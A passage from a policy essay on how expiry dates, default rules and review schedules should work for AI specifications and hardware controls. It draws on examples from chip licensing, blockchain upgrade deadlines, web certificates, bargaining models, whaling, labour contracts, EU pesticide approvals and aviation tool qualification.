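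*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a variant in which the rules have no end date, but the chip's licence must be renewed regularly. Each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but mean more work for owners, especially those who keep their chips off the internet for security.

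Requiring every approver to sign protects each one from rules designed to hurt it. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks block any stricter rule. The expiry date should give that approver a reason to compromise, because its chips will lock down too unless all the approvers agree. This incentive is weaker if approvers can easily extend the old rules.

### Hostages and secret extensions

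If five approvers must all sign new rules and nobody can extend the old ones, any one of them can threaten to let every device lock down unless the others meet its demands. The threat is less believable because that approver would normally suffer too. But Aarne and Petrie point out that an approver might secretly find a way round the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, shutting down its rivals' data centres while keeping its own running.

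Allowing extensions removes this power but creates another way to cheat. All five approvers might sign stricter rules after learning of a new danger. If any one of them can extend the old rules alone, that approver could secretly sign an extension and keep using the old rules in a hidden data centre. The chips there would accept the extension because they cannot detect that newer rules exist.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder but hostage-taking easier. With five approvers, the numbers are:

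| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Approvers who must collude to extend them secretly | Approvers who must refuse in order to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, one more than the number of approvers. A simple majority makes the two kinds of abuse equally hard, but no threshold prevents both. With three approvers, any two could secretly extend the rules or withhold approval to pressure the third.

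Aarne and Petrie propose two technical remedies that could supplement a voting threshold. Chips could prove to outsiders which version of the rules they are running and block a return to an older version after an update, but a country could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and use them in secret. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two sets of rules for the same period. They leave the details of that system to future research.

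Neither remedy deals with open extensions. If three of the five approvers prefer the old rules, they can renew them every three months for as long as they like, much as the US Congress kept extending surveillance powers. The other two can't change the rules or make them lapse, so for them the expiry date works only as a review clause.

Countries that don't want to give others power over their chips could each restrict their own. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each country could lock its chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early, if its rivals do the same. The countries would renew these commitments some time before they expired, so if one failed to renew, the others would know while its old commitment was still in force.

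### A minimum that nobody can take away

A baseline ruleset makes a missed renewal less damaging. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee some uses of a chip whatever the approvers decided. It could allow small groups of chips to do any calculation, or allow particular programs that the authorities had signed as safe. A hospital might then keep running an approved diagnostic model while the approvers argued about new training runs.

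The same guarantee makes mistakes hard to correct. If researchers find a security flaw in the baseline, or learn that an approved model is dangerous, the approvers can't force owners to install a fix. The baseline's limits are also hard to set. A generous baseline would let owners ignore an expired ruleset, while a very strict one would be little better than a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too hard to build into early flexHEGs.

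They also consider a "ratchet", under which the rules can only become more permissive. The devices would start with strict rules, and owners would willingly install each update because it gave them more freedom, so the rules would not need an expiry date. But approvers could never tighten a limit that proved too loose, and better algorithms might eventually make even small training runs dangerous.

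### What people have built so far

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Proof-carrying contracts | Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and machine-checked proofs for one agent under one contract |
| Offline licensing through firmware | A design, though the H100 appears to have the security features it needs |
| Off-switches spread across a chip | A design |
| FlexHEGs | A prototype that measures power use; the rest is a research plan |
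| Joint control of training runs by several parties | A concept with no prototype |

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms, judging off-switches plausible but still in need of research and joint control "speculative". Ansari also lists as an open question what should happen when a party that must sign doesn't respond, which any system of expiring rules would have to settle.

Some of the necessary components are already on sale. The H100 checks that its firmware is genuine and prevents owners from reinstalling old versions, and Intel sells licences that unlock processor features. But these mechanisms protect commercial interests, and a government with physical access to a chip could attack them with far more resources than most customers have.

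Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer begins serious work on them. Any safety specification that took effect in 2027 would probably reach its first expiry date before then, so its parties would have to rely on ordinary software, inspections and legal penalties.

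### Deadlines in blockchain networks

Ethereum's developers built a deadline into its software and then postponed it six times. Until 2022, the network depended on miners, who competed to solve puzzles and earned new currency for each block of transactions they added. The developers planned to replace mining with a system that used much less electricity, but they worried that miners would keep using the old one. In September 2015 they added the "difficulty bomb", which made the puzzles harder by an amount that doubled every 100,000 blocks, or roughly every two weeks. The increase was tiny at first, but it would eventually have made the network too slow to use.

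The replacement took longer than planned, so the developers delayed the bomb in October 2017, February 2019, January 2020, August 2021, December 2021 and June 2022, before ending mining in September 2022. Each delay required operators across the network to install new software, so nobody could renew the old system by doing nothing.

With each of the first two delays, the developers also changed the miners' terms, cutting the reward per block from five units of currency to three, and then to two. The upgrades of January 2020, December 2021 and June 2022 only postponed the bomb. The developers had misjudged when the bomb would have a noticeable effect. In late 2019 the average time between blocks rose from about 13 seconds to about 17, and they had to release the January 2020 upgrade less than a month after a larger one.

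The bomb kept the change on the agenda for seven years and prevented miners from using the old software indefinitely. But when mining ended, some miners launched their own version of the network without the bomb. An expiry date in open software binds only the people who choose to run that software, which is why the chip designers put so much effort into tamper-proof hardware.

Zcash, another blockchain network, was stricter. Each release of its original software, zcashd, shut itself down about 16 weeks after publication, so operators had to install a newer one. The software counted blocks to decide when to stop, so changing the computer's clock couldn't delay the shutdown. These forced updates cleared out old versions with known faults and made it easier to change the network's rules.

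The halt forced operators to update, but not to examine what they were installing. It also made them dependent on the developers. If the developers had stopped publishing releases, every computer running the unmodified software would have shut down within about four months. Operators could avoid this because anyone could edit the public code to remove the halt. A flexHEG would deliberately prevent such edits, so its approvers would need a more dependable way to issue updates.

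### What web certificates show about missed renewals

The largest system of machine-enforced expiry dates is the one for web certificates, which are signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real owner of a web address. Once a site's certificate expires, the browser warns visitors not to continue to the site. Similar certificates protect connections inside companies and telephone networks.

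People often forget to renew certificates, so a service can stop without anyone having decided that it should. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for about 32 million users of the British network O2 for most of a day. Microsoft's Teams service failed for several hours in February 2020 for the same reason. During the US government shutdown that began in December 2018, more than 80 certificates on government websites expired while many of the staff who might have renewed them were on unpaid leave.

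An expired certificate can also remove a protection. In 2017 attackers stole personal data on more than 140 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had a device to inspect encrypted traffic, but the device's certificate had expired, so it let the traffic through uninspected. The company didn't notice the theft for 76 days, until staff renewed the certificate and saw suspicious traffic almost immediately. The expiry of the device's permission had much the same effect as the expiry of a constraint on everyone it was supposed to watch. If the software that enforces the reservoir's ceiling needs a licence, control of the gates should therefore pass to the backup when that licence expires.

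Despite these failures, the industry is making certificates expire sooner. In April 2025, browser makers and the companies that issue certificates voted 29 to 0 for a series of shorter limits on how long certificates can last.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Renewals a year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | about 1 |
| March 2026 | 200 days | about 2 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | about 4 |
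| March 2029 | 47 days | about 8 |

Website certificates have short lifetimes partly because browsers may not learn when one is cancelled early. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen certificate, just as a short licence limits how long someone can use a stolen chip.

The shorter limits also make renewal by hand impractical. If a company has 1,000 certificates and its staff miss one renewal in a hundred, it would have about ten lapses a year with yearly renewals and about 80 with eight renewals a year. The company will almost certainly automate renewals, which supporters of the change wanted to encourage.

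Public logs could also make it harder to extend old rules in secret. Major browsers require evidence that the issuer of a web certificate has entered it in public logs, so the owner of a web address can look for certificates that someone else obtained for that address. AI chips could similarly reject any extension without a signed receipt from a public log. Approvers would then need help from the log's operators to keep an extension secret.

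### What automatic renewal leaves out

Automatic renewal of a web certificate still involves a check. The issuer might ask the website's software to publish a code, which shows that the applicant controls the address. Software can reliably repeat this test every few weeks. But the test doesn't cover whether the website is fraudulent, so fraudsters can renew their certificates too.

Automatically renewing an AI system's permission would have the same strength and weakness. Every night, the verifier could confirm that the reservoir's current controller keeps the water below 100 in the latest world model, then issue a permit for the next day. This would catch a faulty software update much sooner than a review every three years. But the verifier doesn't check whether the ceiling itself is right, so after three years the company could point to more than a thousand successful renewals even though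 nobody had reconsidered the ceiling.

International approvers could fall into the same routine. With three-month lifetimes, they would have to sign new rules or an extension four times a year, and a mistake could shut down data centres around the world. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to let software sign extensions automatically, and meeting the deadline would then show only that the signing software still worked.

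The parties can prevent this by giving the technical check and the agreement separate expiry dates. The verifier could issue daily permits for the reservoir, but only up to 31 December 2029, and only the three parties could move that date, using keys that the verifier can't access. Website certificates already work in a similar way, since they normally stop working if the issuer's own certificate expires. Engineers would look for a technical fault if a daily permit failed to arrive, but without the parties' signatures the company would have to go back to the regulator and the residents.

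The software could also reject the parties' signatures unless they came with a report signed by an independent engineer and dated within the past six months. However, the parties could still sign without reading the report.

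## What should apply if the review fails?

Software can reject a renewal that lacks the right signatures, but the parties have to decide in advance what it does next. For the reservoir, they must choose what will happen on 1 January 2030 if they have no new agreement. The best choice depends partly on why they have none. Their choice also affects how they bargain during 2029, because each party will compare any offer with what it would get by refusing.

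### Three ways to miss the date

The review might never take place, perhaps because the regulator is short of staff or one party stays away on purpose. In that case nobody has learned anything new about the reservoir since the last decision, and the missed date is little evidence of whether the AI is safe.

The review might instead take place but end without agreement, by which time the parties know more. For example, an independent engineer may have found that more than 8 units of water can flow in on one day. Or the engineer may have found nothing wrong, while the parties still disagree about how much flood risk to accept.

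Finally, the parties might agree too late. They could agree to a ceiling of 95 on 20 January, or agree to it on 30 December and then find that engineers need three weeks to verify and install the change. In both cases the parties know the new terms and only have to cover the period before those terms take effect.

A party can easily exploit a single default for all three cases. If a missed review stops the AI, it can stay away, and if the old terms continue, it can refuse every proposal. The agreement can deal with boycotts by letting the engineer report and the other parties proceed without whoever is absent. It can also take account of who caused a delay, since a company that applied on time can't make the regulator work faster.

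### Six possible defaults

| Default | Who may gain from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The limit ends | The company | The valley loses its protection |
| The old terms continue | Whoever prefers the old terms | An outdated rule becomes permanent |
| The system stops | People who want the AI gone | People who depend on the system lose it suddenly |
| A stricter baseline applies | People who prefer the baseline | The baseline may be unsafe or too restrictive to be useful |
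| A majority grants a short extension | The majority | One extension follows another |
| An outside body decides | Whoever expects a favourable ruling | The parties stop looking for a compromise |

An extension or a decision by an outside body still needs a second default, in case the majority doesn't vote or the outside body is also late. The lockdown or baseline ruleset in designs for AI chips is an example of such a default.

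### How the default shapes the bargain

Suppose a new agreement would be worth a total of 10 a year to the company and the residents. They can divide this however they like, for instance by giving the valley cheaper electricity. Without an agreement, each gets whatever the default provides. Suppose also that they split any gain over the default equally.

If the limit ends, the company gets 6 without an agreement and the residents get 0. Agreeing adds 4 to the total, so each gains 2, and they settle at 8 and 2. The same calculation gives very different results for other defaults:

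| Default | Company and residents without an agreement | Total gain from agreeing | Company and residents with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit ends | 6 and 0 | 4 | 8 and 2 |
| The system stops | 0 and 2 | 8 | 4 and 6 |
| The old terms continue | 4 and 4 | 2 | 5 and 5 |

In general:

company's share = 5 + (company's default − residents' default) / 2

The difference between the two default payoffs therefore determines how the parties divide the 10, and their sum determines how much the parties gain by agreeing. This means whoever writes the default settles much of the outcome years before the review.

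Continuing the old terms gives an even split but leaves the least to gain from a review, only 1 for each party. If each must spend 1.5 in engineers' fees and evening work to prepare for the review, neither will prepare. Both would prepare if a failed review stopped the system, because each would then gain 4 from a successful one.

On the other hand, if talks fail, the parties together lose 8 a year if the system stops, compared with 2 if the old terms continue. Stopping is therefore the better default only if it makes failure less than a quarter as likely. If talks fail 40% of the time when the old terms continue, stopping would have to reduce that to below 10%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI agreements.

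The calculation also assumes the parties can compensate each other. Suppose lowering the ceiling to 95 would cost the company 1 and be worth 3 to the residents. If the residents could pay the company 2, both would gain. Without a payment the company would refuse, but many people would object to making residents pay for their own safety. An equal split is also a simplification. If the company loses money every day the AI is off, while the residents can manage without it for months, the residents can hold out for more than half.

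### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Continuing the old terms also makes agreement harder when the parties expect to meet again. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models parties whose preferences change over time and whose latest agreement stays in force until they replace it. These parties disagree more often than they would if the default were fixed. If they are patient enough, they may never agree on a change, even if their preferences are very similar.

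A two-year example shows why. In a dry year, raising the reservoir's ceiling from 100 to 103 would be worth 3 to the company and 1 to the residents. In the wet year that follows, the higher ceiling would be worth 2 to the company but leave the residents worse off by 2. If the new ceiling stays until both agree to lower it, the company will refuse to lower it in the wet year. The residents would end up with 1 − 2 = −1, so they refuse the increase in the dry year, even though it would benefit both parties that year. If the ceiling automatically returns to 100 after a year, the residents accept the increase.

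In the basic model in a 2010 draft of the article, two players choose between two policies. Their preferences are redrawn each period, and both must vote for a change. Dziuda and Loeper prove in the draft that, under certain conditions on those preferences, some fixed default gives the players a higher total payoff than making each decision the default for the next period. They present this as an argument for automatic sunset clauses, which restore a default chosen in advance.

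Their result shows only that one of the two policies would work, so the default must be chosen well. They also construct a case in which carrying decisions over does better, because a player who cares only mildly about today's decision will sometimes give way to one who cares a lot. The players also may not adopt a sunset clause that would help them overall. A player who expects the other to accept a change without an end date will veto the end date to secure a better position next time.

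Letting everything lapse also causes problems. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) model two parties that bargain over spending on a public good in two periods. Both can foresee how each party's ideal amount will change. In each period, a randomly chosen party makes a proposal, which takes effect only if the other accepts it. If the default without a deal is zero spending, the amount spent depends on who proposes. If the default is to continue existing spending, the amount either still depends on who proposes or stays at an outdated level. In both cases, another plan would usually have made one party better off without hurting the other.

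Bowen and colleagues show that the parties can avoid this waste by combining a permanent amount that suits the later period with a temporary increase or cut for the earlier one. With more than two periods, they need several temporary amounts with different end dates. If they can't foresee how conditions will change, they can make the amount depend on those conditions, as in ancient Egypt, where the tax rate varied with the flooding of the Nile. The reservoir parties could agree on a permanent ceiling of 95, a temporary allowance of 5 that ends in 2029, and a lower ceiling whenever the mountain snow is unusually deep.

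Such a plan is efficient but not necessarily fair. In the model, the first proposer has to offer the other party only what it would get by refusing, so the old default still determines who receives most of the benefit. The model also leaves out anyone who isn't part of the negotiation, such as people in the next valley.

An earlier model is more favourable to continuing terms. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) found that both parties can expect to do better when spending continues than when it lapses, if they are patient, power changes hands often and their views aren't far apart. But the model assumes a stable environment. The choice between the two defaults therefore depends heavily on how fast conditions change, and AI systems and their uses are changing quickly.

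### Licences that continue while the regulator decides

American law protects licence holders from a regulator's delays. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency is considering its renewal, if the holder submitted a complete application on time. Owners of nuclear reactors normally have to apply at least five years before their licence expires to get this protection.

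The energy company Entergy applied in April 2007 to renew the licences of two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City. The licences were due to expire in September 2013 and December 2015, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't renew them until September 2018. The reactors kept running and supplied about a quarter of the electricity used in the city and neighbouring Westchester County. The Commission continued to inspect them and could still have ordered a shutdown. New York State opposed the renewal and negotiated directly with Entergy, and in January 2017 they agreed that both reactors would close by 2021.

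The rule sets no limit on how long an agency may take. Merrimack Station, a coal-fired power plant in New Hampshire, had a permit to discharge water into a river. The Clean Water Act limits such permits to five years, and this one's term ended in 1997, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not issue a replacement until 2020.

This default makes sense when the delay is the regulator's fault and the holder can't prevent it. But a holder that expects stricter terms on renewal benefits from a slow decision. An AI company could apply for renewal on time, answer every question as late as the rules allow, and run the system for years under its old permission.

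### Whaling and New York's labour contracts

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The text required the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits. Changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes cast, and without that majority they stay at zero.

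Scientists did much of the work the review called for. They assessed several whale populations and devised a formula for safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But the members wanted inspection rules in place before using the formula and never agreed on them, and some opposed commercial whaling however large the stocks were. In 2018 the members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. The moratorium is still in force, more than 35 years after its review date.

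This default has helped whales, and some populations have recovered strongly, but it has also driven members away from the common rules. Norway used its right to object and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. An AI developer that could never get an outdated ban lifted might similarly leave a voluntary agreement and drop the safety commitments it made there.

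New York's public-sector labour law keeps old terms in force for a different reason. The state forbids public employees to strike, so an employer could otherwise wait for a contract to expire and then impose worse conditions. Since 1982 employers have had to honour all the terms of an expired contract until the two sides negotiate a new one, unless the union strikes.

Keeping the old terms in force after expiry protects the weaker side but makes waiting easier. When Bill de Blasio became mayor of New York City in January 2014, all of the city's roughly 150 labour contracts had expired. The teachers' contract had run out in October 2009, and the teachers didn't reach a new agreement until May 2014. The previous mayor had refused to pay the raises the unions wanted for past years, and the unions could wait for his successor while their old conditions continued. Many public contracts in the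 state also include yearly raises for experience that continue after expiry, so the old terms can become more expensive for the employer.

New York has sent failed contract talks with police officers and firefighters to an outside panel since 1974. The panel has one member from each side and a neutral chair, and it sets the terms. *The Long Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2010) found that reliance on arbitration in New York had fallen considerably over three decades, although critics had expected negotiators to stop compromising and leave every decision to the panel. It also found that the panels awarded raises similar to those that other parties negotiated. But arbitrators can compare a firefighter's pay with pay in other cities, while a panel deciding how much catastrophic risk an AI system may impose would have much less to compare it with.

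### Pesticide approvals in the European Union

European pesticide law approves active substances, the ingredients that kill the pest or weed, for a limited time. A first approval normally lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to 15. The French Senate's *Note actu Omnibus X securite alimentaire* explains that the end dates let the authorities re-examine substances in light of new science. However, if a decision is late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, the European Commission must postpone the end date, so in practice the old terms continue by default.

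For example, the first European approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in 2012, but the Commission postponed the date four times between 2010 and 2022. It did so in 2016 because member states couldn't agree on a renewal, though they later approved one for five years. In 2022 it postponed the date again because the scientific assessment was late. In 2023 member states again failed to reach a sufficient majority for or against renewal, so the Commission made the decision itself and renewed the approval for ten years.

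In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant these extensions automatically. Extensions must be exceptional, and the Commission must examine whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing most of the end dates. The proposal, part of a package known as Omnibus X, would make approvals unlimited in time except for two groups of substances, according to Agence Europe's *Pesticides*. The first group is candidates for substitution, which are hazardous substances that the EU wants to replace with safer ones. The second is substances approved under an exception for serious dangers to plant health. The Commission would reassess selected substances and could still review any approval if a concern arose. The proposal also aims to make renewal procedures faster and more targeted, according to the European Parliament's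 summary, *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements*.

The member states' governments want to keep more of the expiry dates. In September 2026 they backed unlimited approvals only for low-risk substances, as The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports. Other substances would be approved for 15 years at first and 25 years at each renewal, with exceptions. A substance first approved in 2027 might not be reassessed a second time until 2067, compared with 2052 under the current maximum terms.

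The governments hoped to reach a deal with the European Parliament by the end of 2026. But the Parliament has put off examining the package until 2027, according to Mao (2026) in *«Avec Omnibus X, le futur sera encore pire !»*. Sandin (2026) reports in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* that members of the Parliament had struggled to find a compromise.

The campaign group PAN Europe argues in *Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* that without periodic reassessment, many pesticides could stay on the market despite growing evidence of harm. The record of late reviews when nothing expires supports that concern. But the current expiry dates are weaker than they look, because a late review already leads to an extension. Their remaining advantage is that the Commission has to adopt each extension openly and opponents can challenge it in court, as they did successfully in 2025. If approvals had no expiry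 date, a missed reassessment would produce no decision to challenge.

Hiring more reviewers would deal with the delays more directly. Table.Media's *Food and Feed Omnibus* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner acknowledged bottlenecks in approvals and that the Commission had signalled it would provide more staff.

### The case for stopping and the case for continuity

The argument for stopping an unreviewed AI system is that its operator should bear the burden of uncertainty. The operator earns money from the system and usually has the best information about it, so it is well placed to make sure that a review takes place. If its permission continues without a review, it can profit from other people's delays.

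Ruling out the old terms can also improve the review itself. *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) models a decision-maker who can keep the status quo, make a moderate change or make a radical one. Forbidding the status quo can motivate them to find out which change is best. This is worth doing when the status quo is unlikely to be right, but it does more harm than good when the status quo is probably right. This supports a strict default for AI specifications that are likely to be badly out of date, and a milder one for those that probably still work.

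Defenders of continuity answer that stopping a system can do harm. If an AI allocates a hospital's beds or balances a power grid, shutting it down because a regulator missed a deadline would hurt patients or households. A similar argument arises in European pesticide politics. In *X Marks The Spot*, Thin (2026) describes a part of the Commission's proposal that would let countries keep using a pesticide for up to three years after officials found it highly toxic, if farmers had no alternative. In *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026), PAN Europe objects that longer grace periods would prolong the use of hazardous products.

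A threat to stop an essential system may also not be credible. If everyone expects the government to step in on the last day, the company has little reason to prepare for a shutdown, and instead of stopping by default, the system keeps running on repeated emergency extensions.

The best reply is that the rules partly cause the dependence. A hospital that knows it might have to stop using its AI on a certain date has a reason to keep staff who can allocate beds without it. If the AI's permission always continues, the hospital may let those skills disappear, making it harder to stop at every later review. People who favor letting the permission continue can respond that the regulator could require regular practice without the AI, which would preserve the skills without threatening patients. That would work if the regulator enforced it, and the practice would also reveal how much harm a real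 stop would do.

Estimating the costs can narrow the disagreement. Suppose turning off the reservoir's AI costs the valley 20 a month in lost electricity and irrigation, and a flood would cost 5,000. Turning it off is worthwhile if that reduces the monthly chance of a flood by more than 0.4 percentage points (20 / 5,000). A missed meeting alone would persuade few people that the risk is that high, but an engineer's report that the inflow limit is wrong might.

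If the possible harm were 1,000 times greater, a reduction of one in 250,000 a month would be enough. Estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI systems differ by far more than that, so the calculation can't settle the choice. But it suggests that an unexplained failure to review a very dangerous system should count for more than the same failure for a low-risk one.

### Can a stricter baseline avoid the choice?

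A baseline ruleset would let the system continue in a safer, less profitable way. Suppose the AI has to keep the water below 80 if the reservoir parties fail to agree. This is worth 2 a year to the company and 3 to the residents, who still get some electricity and irrigation. Agreeing would add 5 to the total, which the parties would split equally, giving the company 4.5 and the residents 5.5.

The baseline would give both parties more reason to negotiate than continuing the old terms would. If the review failed, they would together lose 5 a year under the baseline, compared with 8 if the AI stopped. The baseline is a better default than the old terms if it makes failure less than 40% as likely as it would be under those terms. It is also better than stopping the AI, unless it makes failure more than 1.6 times as likely as it would be with stopping as the default.

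These advantages depend on both sides disliking the baseline. If the residents valued a nearly empty lake at 7, agreeing would add only 1, and they would have little reason to attend the review. If the company could earn 5 under the baseline, it would lose little if the review failed. The parties may also disagree about the baseline as much as about the original ceiling, though it can be easier to agree on a baseline years before anyone knows who will want to use it.

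The baseline must also protect against the problem that made the review fail. A ceiling of 80 leaves more room for a large inflow, but it wouldn't protect people fishing downstream from sudden gate movements. Faults in the baseline can go unnoticed if nobody uses it, so the parties should test it and keep its proof up to date. They must also allow time to lower the lake.

For more general AI systems, a baseline could restrict what the system does or how far its use spreads. An AI agent that normally changes a company's software by itself might be limited to suggesting changes for a person to approve. A regulator could also let existing customers keep a service while barring new customers and new uses. That would protect people who already depend on the system and stop dependence from growing during the dispute.

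The baseline removes the dilemma only for systems that can do something useful with much less risk, and some can't. If the concern is that a model deceives its supervisors, giving it fewer tasks may not make it safe enough, and it may have to stop operating. If an AI controls a patient's ventilator, a restricted mode might be more dangerous than the old terms, and the AI may have to keep running under close human supervision.

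The reservoir parties could combine these defaults, because each suits a different kind of failure:

| What went wrong | What applies from 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|
| The company didn't apply on time or withheld data | The baseline, at once |
| The company applied on time, but the regulator was late | The old terms for up to 90 days with no new uses of the gates, then the baseline |
| The parties disagree, and the engineer found a new danger | The baseline, or a full stop if the baseline doesn't cover the danger |
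| The parties disagree, and the engineer found no new danger | One extension of 90 days if the regulator and one other party vote for it, then the baseline |
| The parties agreed, but too late to install the change | The stricter of the old and new ceilings until engineers have verified the change |

Under these rules, the company can't gain much from a slow regulator, and the residents can't shut down the AI by staying at home. But the engineer's finding would matter a lot, so the parties would have a new reason to fight over who appoints the engineer. They would need to settle that in the original agreement, when none of them knows what the engineer will find.

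## How long should a specification last, and what should bring the review forward?

Nothing so far explains why the reservoir agreement should end on 31 December 2029 rather than a year earlier or later. A short term makes the parties meet more often, but a long one may leave them with a specification that no longer fits the river, the AI or what they want. A simple cost model can help them choose a date, though it also shows how much change a date alone will fail to catch.

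### Balancing the cost of reviews against the cost of delay

Suppose a review costs *C*, including the engineers' fees and everyone's time. The specification becomes outdated at a rate of *r* times a year, and an outdated specification costs *L* a year until the next review corrects it.

If the parties meet every *T* years, reviews cost them *C*/*T* a year. The chance that the specification goes stale between two reviews is about *rT*. On average this happens halfway through, so the specification stays stale for *T*/2. The expected loss is therefore *rLT*²/2 per interval, or *rLT*/2 a year:

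yearly cost ≈ *C*/*T* + *rLT*/2

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*C* / *rL*)

If a review costs 1, a stale specification costs 16 a year, and the specification goes stale once every two years on average (*r* = 0.5), the best interval between reviews is six months. If it goes stale four times as often (*r* = 2), the best interval is three months.

| Time between reviews (*r* = 0.5) | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of staleness | Total |
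|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

The formula is accurate only for short intervals, because *rT* overstates the chance that a specification will go stale over a long one. Calculated exactly, the two best intervals are about six and a half months and a little over three and a half months, and the total for two-year reviews falls from 8.5 to 6.4.

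The parties won't know *r* and *L* precisely, but moderate errors do little harm. If *L* is really 64 instead of 16, they should meet every three months. If they met every six months instead, their total burden would be only 25% higher than necessary.

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes another formula, this one for how often a company should re-examine the rules its AI systems apply. It divides a constant by the product of how often a rule changes, how much the changes matter, how much else depends on the rule, and how uncertain its interpretation is. Quadrupling the rate of change cuts the interval to about a quarter rather than a half, partly because the formula has no separate term for the cost of a review. Nobody has tested the formula in the field, but Sarker's point that different rules need different schedules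 applies to the reservoir too. The parties could check the inflow limit after every wet season and reconsider the acceptable flood risk every three years.

### What the model leaves out

Frequent reviews can tire the reviewers. Suppose they always notice a stale specification when they meet every six months, but only half the time when they meet every three months. The total for quarterly reviews then rises from 5 to 7, compared with 4 for six-monthly reviews.

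If a review takes three months, because the parties must gather evidence, argue and put new terms in place, every stale specification stays in force three months longer. In the example, this adds 2 to the yearly cost however often reviews are held, so speeding up reviews may help more than holding them more often. A review can also come too soon to be useful, as the European auditors found with laws that had not yet produced enough data.

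The most serious omission concerns rare catastrophes. A one in 1,000 chance each year of losing 16,000 gives the same *L* as a certain loss of 16, but few people would treat the two alike, especially if the loss were permanent. Estimates of such chances also vary enormously. If two experts' estimates of *L* differ by a factor of 10,000, their best review intervals differ by a factor of 100, roughly six months versus two days. People cannot renegotiate a specification every two days, so the expert who fears the larger loss should ask for a stricter limit instead of more frequent reviews.

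### Fixed dates and event triggers

The model assumes that the parties discover a problem only at a scheduled review. An event trigger could bring them together sooner. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to time an outside check on whether an AI company follows its own safety framework.

- **Ad hoc reviews** fit around the company's other work. They can leave long gaps, and the company can wait for a moment when it expects a good result.
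- **Time-based reviews** give outsiders more confidence that checks will continue. But staff may improve their conduct just before the date and relax afterwards, which the paper calls "review-time behavior".
- **Event-based reviews** follow a defined occurrence, such as a planned release or a major incident. Staff then behave carefully when the risk is highest. But companies will resist a review that could delay a release, and problems can grow unnoticed if no trigger occurs for a long time.

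Homewood and colleagues suggest ad hoc compliance reviews as a minimal approach and yearly ones for more ambitious companies, since more frequent reviews may not be worth the cost. They base this judgement on practice in other industries, not on an experiment with different intervals. The same schedule may not suit reviews of the framework itself.

A regulator could reduce behaviour timed to the review by keeping the date secret. If it inspected at completely random times, twice a year on average, the average time between a problem arising and the next inspection would be six months, compared with three months if it inspected every six months. Choosing one random day in each half-year would keep some of the surprise and reduce the average to three and a half months.

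### When an aviation tool needs a new approval

Aviation has detailed rules for deciding when a change undermines an earlier approval. Aircraft software developers use tools to write code and check it for errors. A faulty tool could introduce an error or miss one, so when a tool replaces human checks, its users may have to show that it is dependable enough. DO-330, published in 2011, is the standard for showing this.

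Approval covers a tool's use on a specific system. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describes three cases for reusing an approved tool:

1. **Nothing has changed.** The user confirms that the version, requirements and operating environment are the same, and that the new project does not demand a higher level of assurance.
2. **Only the environment has changed**, for example because the user has upgraded a workstation. The user must show that the earlier tests still represent the conditions in which the tool will run, and re-examine the checks made in the old environment. The tool's developer need not take part.
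3. **The tool has changed.** An impact analysis must identify what needs checking again.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) also calls for an impact analysis after either kind of change for tools approved under an earlier standard.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) interprets DO-330 to mean that a change of any size is relevant if it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the safety objectives that the output supports. The old approval remains valid only if the applicant proves that it still holds.

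The verifier in the reservoir agreement is a tool of this kind. Moving it to a new data centre might change nothing relevant, but editing one line about the speed of the gates might invalidate every proof it has accepted. Under a rule like DO-330's, the company would have to show which case applied before relying on the verifier again, so the regulator wouldn't have to find the fault first.

None of Pothon's three cases depends on a date. That suits a tool whose purpose stays the same, but it would miss a change in how much flood risk the residents will accept. Zietsman therefore proposes that documents governing AI systems, such as an agent's standing instructions, state which events invalidate them, how long they last otherwise, and who must start the review.

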